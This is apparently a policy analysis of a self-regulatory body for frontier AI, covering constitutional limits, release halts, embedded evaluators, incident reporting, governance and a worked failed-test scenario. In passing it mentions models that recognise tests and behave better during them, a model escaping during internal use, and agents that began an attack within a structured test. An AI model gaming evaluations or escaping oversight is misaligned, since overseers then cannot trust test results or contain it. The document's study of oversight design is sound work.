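The Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025, and in April 2026 the trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed its whole complaint. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held that FINRA is a private entity, so the president does not have to appoint its officers. FINRA therefore still regulates brokers much as before. But the 2024 ruling remains a warning to anyone who wants to let an AI body shut a company out of the market by itself.

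### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, thinks the whole design is unlawful. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that there can be no FINRA for AI because "FINRA itself is unconstitutional." His argument rests mainly on the Appointments Clause rather than on private nondelegation. The clause requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress can let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint junior officers. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal law, but none of them was appointed in any of these ways.

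Defenders of an SRO have a good answer to the private nondelegation objection. Thomas would give the supervisor the final say within the executive branch on rules and appeals, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to it. In its article on an AI regulator, the Cato Institute would let a private body test models and recommend action, but an agency would either make the decision to suspend a model or have to complete a "prompt and independent agency review" before the suspension took effect. Under these proposals, the SRO would be helping a public agency, as the coal producers did after 1937.

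That answer works less well against Morgan. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were federal officers because they had real discretion in running hearings, even though the SEC could review their decisions. An SRO's hearing officers would do similar work, so agency review would not by itself exempt them from the Appointments Clause. Their best defence is that they do not work for the government. Howell and the Fifth Circuit accepted this defence for FINRA and the horse-racing authority. In its brief in the horse-racing case, the Cato Institute replies that Congress cannot escape the Constitution by giving federal power to a private corporation. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the companies in that case, has asked the Supreme Court to decide the point.

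Congress can also tie a nominally private body so closely to the government that the constitutional rules for government agencies apply to it. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a challenge to the audit regulator created after Enron, both sides accepted that the regulator's board was part of the government. The SEC could dismiss board members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board, and it struck down the limit on dismissing board members.

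On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will because they carry out executive functions. It overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices might hold no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). An agency that could block AI models would almost certainly have executive power, so Congress could not protect its head from dismissal.

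Thomas relies on the SRO's own board for independence, which works only while courts regard the SRO as private. His suggestion that the statute might name the first independent directors carries some risk. If a court decided that those directors were federal officers, Congress would have had no right to choose them, and the president could probably dismiss them. Letting an independent committee choose the first board would be safer.

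### Juries and free speech

Members fined by a self-regulatory body may have a right to a jury. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty on him and his firm. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in federal court, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the penalty was meant to punish. The Court left in place a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers, without a jury, for breaking new workplace-safety rules.

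An AI developer accused of faking its test results could argue that its case resembles Jarkesy's. One accused of skipping a compulsory test would have a weaker claim, because traditional law had no such duty. It is also unclear how far the right to a jury applies when a private body imposes the fine. Alpine and a related firm raised this question, but Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell ruled they had to take it directly to an appeals court. An order to stop a release is easier to defend on this ground than a fine, because judges have traditionally granted such orders without juries.

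The halt is more vulnerable to a free-speech claim. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1979, however, a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on his decision.

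Software makes the question harder because it both expresses ideas and does things. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking DVDs that a hackers' magazine had posted on its website. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code could be speech, but upheld a judge's ban on the program because the ban targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support halting a model that breaks into banks, but a halt imposed because a model's political answers were misleading would probably fail.

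Courts have not settled whether blocking the release of a frontier model restricts speech. The developer of an open model may have the strongest claim that it does, since releasing the model means publishing a file. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers looks more like a service provider. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If blocking a release does restrict speech, the government would probably have to prove the danger and get a court's decision quickly, as it had to in the film-censorship cases.

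### An order to halt on a Friday afternoon

Suppose Congress has created an AI SRO under the Commerce Department, and a developer plans to release a model on Monday. On Friday afternoon the SRO's testers report that the model can break into a bank's network with its safeguards switched on. The SRO orders an immediate halt. The developer says that the test network was unrealistically easy to attack and that a delay will cost it a large contract.

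If the order binds the developer until it wins an appeal, the order is vulnerable to legal challenge. The Fifth Circuit would probably object that a private body had used coercive power without permission. In the D.C. Circuit, the developer would cite *Alpine*. The SRO could reply that a delay of a few days is much less serious than expulsion, which would have put Alpine out of business. The distinction is reasonable, but no court has decided how long a private body may stop a company's product on its own authority.

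It would be safer for the Secretary of Commerce, or an official whose decisions the Secretary can overturn, to confirm the order before Monday. The Secretary needs that power to overturn because in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Supreme Court objected to patent judges whose rulings no Senate-confirmed official could review. The confirming official would need to see the test records and the developer's reply, and give reasons. Signing the SRO's order without reading it would invite the argument that the SRO had made the decision.

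A general rule could give the official time to confirm a halt. The Commerce Department might approve a rule requiring every developer to submit its final model for testing and then wait 72 hours before releasing it. The wait would bind the developer because the department had approved it for everyone, so the SRO would not need to stop anyone over the weekend. If the official did not confirm the halt within the 72 hours, the developer could release the model.

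For models already on sale, waiting a weekend to confirm a halt may be too long. An official on call could confirm it within hours on limited evidence, but the developer would need a full hearing soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension to begin before a hearing because the state had good reason to suspect him, but it ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI developer that waited two months for a hearing might already have lost its customers to a rival.

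A court reviewing the confirmed halt would ask whether Congress had authorised such orders, whether the department had approved the test before the SRO used it, and whether the official had made an independent decision. It would also look at the evidence. The developer's complaint about the test network might well fail, since judges usually defer to an agency on technical questions, but the official would have to answer it. If the halt counted as a restriction on speech, the court would ask whether a narrower restriction would have worked, such as releasing the model only to banks and security researchers.

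### Agency control costs independence

Each of these safeguards gives the Commerce Department more influence over the SRO. As the Cato Institute points out, fixing the constitutional problem this way threatens the reason for having a private regulator. Close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, while loose supervision leaves a private body wielding public power.

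*Trump v. Slaughter* increases the political risk of having a government official confirm a halt. Before it, Congress might have given that job to a commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss. Now the president could order the official to confirm a halt against a company he disliked, or to reject one against a company he favoured. A court could strike down an unjustified halt, but it would have much more trouble overturning a refusal to confirm one, because judges rarely force an agency to take enforcement action.

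The SRO would keep some independence, since its board could still decide what to test and which halts to recommend. It could also publish its findings when an official overruled it, because a private body doesn't need government power to express an opinion. Publication would embarrass an administration that had let a dangerous model through. But the government would be most likely to classify the most alarming results, those on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

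## Which powers and safeguards would let a body stop an unsafe release

An official can confirm a halt within 72 hours only if someone has already obtained the model, tested it and reported the result. A developer could obstruct any of these steps, and so could a body whose members control its board or budget. Most features that would prevent such obstruction would suit a public regulator as well as a supervised SRO.

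### Access before release and during internal use

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, each developer currently decides who may test its models, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A developer that expects a bad result can choose a different tester or have no tester at all.

Thomas would make access compulsory for members of his SRO. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. It would require developers to give their models to the National Security Agency for review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness.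 The bill also requires a new review only after a "substantial" modification, so a developer might avoid one by making many small changes.

A review before release comes too late if the model escapes while only the developer's staff are using it. Thomas would make models for internal use pass safety tests too. So would the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The bill would put government evaluators inside the companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate what they find. Escalation may matter most, since a quarterly report could appear weeks after a model had escaped.

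Evaluators also need to be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out any organisation that developers own or govern, that does other significant business with them, or whose pay depends on its findings. Accenture would probably not qualify because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The signatories also ask developers to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

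A waiting period would give evaluators more time. Dario Amodei's November outline for a law includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Both rules would be hard to enforce because an evaluator would have to work out which model helped write which part of the next one.

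### Hidden tests and incident reports

The hidden tests that Hassabis wants might not stay secret for long. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every test question. The body would need a steady supply of new tests, or its own copy of the model, which foreign spies would want to steal. Thomas would borrow engineers from the developers to help draft rules, but those engineers should not see the hidden tests. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual during it.

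The body also needs to know how the developer did its own testing. Since August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office still relies partly on developers' own definitions of safety. She proposes a public classification of the choices developers make, such as when to stop testing. If two developers both reported finding no sign of a danger, officials could then see that one had looked for two days and the other for three weeks.

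Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests miss. California already requires them, and New York's law takes effect in January. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and began their attack inside such a test. Congress could close this gap if it defined an incident by its effect on outsiders.

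### Halts, penalties and a supervisor that steps in

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The most important of those tools is the power to halt a release.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until officials approved it. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model. Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says this would arguably make a dangerous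 release harder to prevent than it is today. This argument has merit because the draft would stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one in June.

The Cato Institute suggests two milder measures. A model with minor faults could get a provisional certificate and a deadline for repairs. Congress could also decide whether a disputed model may stay on sale under temporary safeguards during an appeal. For example, a model that can hack might be sold only to banks and security companies. Temporary safeguards would be less useful when the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked, as it was with Fable 5.

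Penalties need to range from mild to severe, since the SEC rarely used its powers over private regulators when all of them were drastic. Thomas would start with extra testing for a borderline model and closer monitoring of repeat offenders, then move to fines, suspension of the model and, in extreme cases, a ban on operating. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. A developer earning $70 billion a year might pay that and keep selling, since it is only about a tenth of its daily revenue. For a developer earning $500 million a year, the fine is nearly 15 times daily revenue. A fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would put similar pressure on both.

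Even a body with all these powers can fail to use them, as the NASD did when its dealers kept spreads wide. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor could then step in, but only if it knew about the danger, so testers should send every failed result to the supervisor and the SRO at the same time.

The president could still tell the supervisor to do nothing. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general see developers' confidential safety reports and share in enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But secrets are more likely to leak when more offices hold them.

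### Who sits on the board

Thomas wants independent governors to hold a narrow majority, like the 12 to 10 majority on FINRA's board. In April he wanted every member company to have a seat. With a dozen developers, the board would have needed at least 26 governors for the independents to have a majority of two. In July he proposed that developers elect a smaller number of governors, which would also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that suited it. He does not say whether each developer would have one vote or the largest would have more.

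A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the board's choice. Requiring a majority of both the independent and the industry governors should keep out the industry's friends, but it would also let six of the ten industry governors reject anybody known to be strict. If three of the 12 independent seats fell vacant in the meantime, the industry would have a majority on the board. Letting governors stay until their successors arrived would prevent that.

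Besides leaving dismissals to the board, Thomas would give governors staggered terms of more than four years, so that no single administration could reshape the whole board with its veto. Independent governors may still grow closer to the industry over time. Critics of FINRA call this problem "composition drift", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A governor could join the board with no ties to AI and later buy shares in a developer or advise one of its investors. The body could require governors to disclose such ties every year and to sell the shares.

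Hassabis imagines eminent computer scientists on the board. Thomas would rather have people who are good at challenging managers, because the staff would do the technical work.

### Money and staff

Accountants once refused to fund an investigation by their own oversight board. To prevent developers from doing the same, Thomas proposes funding the body through a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates. The minimum matters because the supervisor would approve the budget and might want to underfund a body that annoyed the White House.

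If companies bought $200 billion of AI computing a year, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave $100 million for tests and other costs. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the charge would have to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise, Google could avoid the charge while rivals that rented computers paid it.

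High salaries would help the body recruit engineers, but they would not stop examiners from hoping for a job at the developer they examine. Thomas thinks full-time staff would become loyal to the SRO. But KPMG used people it had hired from the audit regulator to learn which audits the regulator would inspect, which suggests that loyalty is not enough. A long ban on such moves would deter good applicants, since only about a dozen companies do this work. The body could instead pay departing examiners to wait a year before joining a developer they had examined.

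The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, few enough that it thinks the government might test their models faster and more independently than private assessors. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the necessary security clearances. Both arguments depend on Congress paying for enough government testers.

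### Safety officers, whistleblowers and published decisions

Thomas would have each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license officers who sign off on tests. An officer who signed a false result could then lose the licence and be unable to do the same job at a rival. The weakness is that the developer would still pay the officer's salary and control what the officer could see. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan goes further. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would have a chief safety officer report to the company's board and have executives certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

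An AI developer's staff take a bigger risk by reporting problems than the engineers at Peach Bottom did, because those engineers did not work for the plant's owner. Connecticut has passed a law on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection, as Tam describes in *United States*. But legal protection against dismissal works slowly, and a worried employee may not know what the company's confidentiality rules allow. A self-regulatory body could add a membership rule that talking to its examiners does not breach confidentiality.

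Published decisions let outsiders check whether the body treats its members equally. By contrast, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's reviews of new models as a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published by October, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. The Paris call would put test results that are not sensitive into a public directory, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The results that matter most for a halt would often be too sensitive for such a directory, but the body could still publish the rule, the outcome and the vote.

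### Which developers would have to join

Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger. A company could stay below the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The supervisor could therefore change or replace the threshold, or name individual companies that had organised themselves to avoid it. Members could advise on these decisions but not make them.

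The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the company offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the law might not cover it in the months after its launch.

The supervisor might also abuse its power over the threshold by raising it to spare a company the president liked or by naming one he disliked. This would be harder if the supervisor had to publish its reasons and its decisions could be appealed to a court.

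### Open models and foreign developers

An open model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, so a body has to stop an unsafe one before publication. American developers could be required to submit their models before publishing them. Thomas would keep developers of open models out of the SRO and have the supervisor write their rules. The supervisor would also keep a register of open models that had passed its tests, which taxpayers would fund. Companies could offer an open model to customers only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards.

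Foreign developers would have no vote on the rules, but any model they kept on their own servers would need the SRO's certificate before American cloud hosts could offer it. Thomas opposes admitting Chinese firms as members because they could not get security clearances for the most sensitive tests. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese-developed open models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

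These measures would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, since a criminal could download an unregistered Chinese model and run it at home. Thomas accepts that no scheme can fully solve this and hopes that countries will eventually recognise one another's tests.

Foreign open models also complicate the safety limit. Stopping an American model does little good if criminals can download one that is just as dangerous. The body could therefore base the limit on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, but the limit would then weaken every time somebody published a more dangerous open model.

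### Rules that only large developers can afford

Critics fear that established developers will write rules that are too expensive for newcomers to follow. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance hardly matters. Thomas's argument holds only for the largest developers. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion on training, but 20% to those of a company that spends $100 million.

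He also points out that the supervisor could reject unfair rules, and that would-be competitors and their investors could object during the public comment period. They would need time and lawyers, and minor changes could take effect before anyone commented. The tests that Thomas would fund for open models could also be free for small developers. The Cato Institute would exempt models built for a single purpose from irrelevant standards, although its plan for several specialised bodies could lead developers to look for the most lenient one.

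Rules can also burden small or open developers in ways other than cost. A 30-day delay is harder on a start-up with one product than on Google, and a rule can demand something that an open developer cannot do, however much it spends. For each rule, the supervisor could ask whether a small company could meet it in another, equally safe way. If not, the rule might still be worth having, because a start-up's model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers just as well as Google's could.

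### A failed test one week before launch

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to launch a model, testers report that the model, with its safeguards on, helped volunteers with no hacking experience break into five of 20 simulated company networks. That is a 25% success rate, and the safety limit is 10%. The developer replies that two of the five networks contained a mistake that would have let anybody in.

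If it is right, the score falls to three of 18, or about 17%. That is still above the limit but much less conclusive. A model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed on at least five of 20 networks only about 4% of the time, but on at least three of 18 about 27% of the time. A retest on 100 new networks would be more convincing, because such a model would succeed on 17 or more only about 2% of the time. Suppose the retest takes four days.

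Under a voluntary body like SAFA, the staff ask the developer to wait. A cautious developer agrees to a retest, and a short delay may settle the matter. A developer in a hurry asks for a review on Tuesday. Any rival on the panel has a commercial interest in the result, and its lawyers worry that a vote against the launch could look like an illegal boycott. On Wednesday the developer refuses the retest, which the body cannot run without access to the model. The developer launches on Monday, citing its own tests. The body can expel it and, if their agreement allows, publish the failed result. Cloud providers or customers might then refuse the model. The FTC could bring a deception case, but only after the launch and only if the developer had publicly promised to obey the body. The White House could also use export controls, regardless of the body's view.

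**Under a supervised SRO**, the Commerce Department has already approved a rule that no model may go on sale while a failed test is under review, so the result automatically delays the launch. The department receives the result on the same day as the developer. On Tuesday the SRO hands over its records, and the developer identifies the two faulty networks. The retest ends on Saturday. If the model succeeds on only eight of 100 networks, it can launch on time. If it succeeds on 17, a department official reads the evidence and the developer's reply on Sunday and confirms the halt. The developer appeals, and in the meantime may sell the model to approved security companies.

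This process could fail before the week begins. If the members had persuaded the SRO to set the limit at 30% and the supervisor had lacked the expertise to object, the model would have passed. On Sunday, the official might refuse to confirm the halt because the president wanted the launch to go ahead. A judge could also suspend the halt, especially if the official had ignored the complaint about the faulty networks.

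**Under a public regulator**, the outcome depends on the law:

- With a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the developer cannot launch without approval, so any doubt about the test counts against it. The danger is that an agency with too few engineers takes months to check a complaint that the SRO would have settled in days.
- Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would already have had the model for about three weeks and could take another 30 days. If the government missed that deadline too, the developer could launch.
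- Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, and then only if it thinks the danger is imminent. The department would have to convince a judge by Monday that a catastrophe was coming. A score on simulated networks would probably not be enough, and the model would go on sale.

The SRO would probably resolve the dispute fastest, and a licensing agency would be the hardest to defy. Anthropic's draft might be no more effective than a voluntary body at stopping this model's release.

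### What a safety limit needs

The table assumes that the limit has to hold against a developer that disagrees with it.

| Feature | How much the limit depends on it | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Essential | Yes, or the developer can refuse |
| Access during internal use | Essential for dangers that arise before release | Yes, or the developer can refuse |
| Tests the developer has not seen | Essential | No |
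| A halt that holds during review | Essential | Yes |
| Penalties larger than the gain from defiance | Essential | Yes |
| A supervisor that can act if the body does not | Essential | Yes |
| Funding that no developer can withhold | Essential | Yes, unless members pay years in advance |
| A membership threshold that members cannot set | Essential | Yes |
| A board with an independent majority | Helpful, and essential if no supervisor can overrule the board | No |
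| Incident reports | Helpful | Yes, though some states already require them |
| High pay and limits on staff moving to developers | Helpful | No, for a private body |
| Licensed safety officers | Helpful | Only to make the licence compulsory |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Helpful | Yes, beyond what members agree to |
| Published decisions | Helpful | No |
| Rules for open and foreign models | Helpful, but cannot reach every user | Yes |
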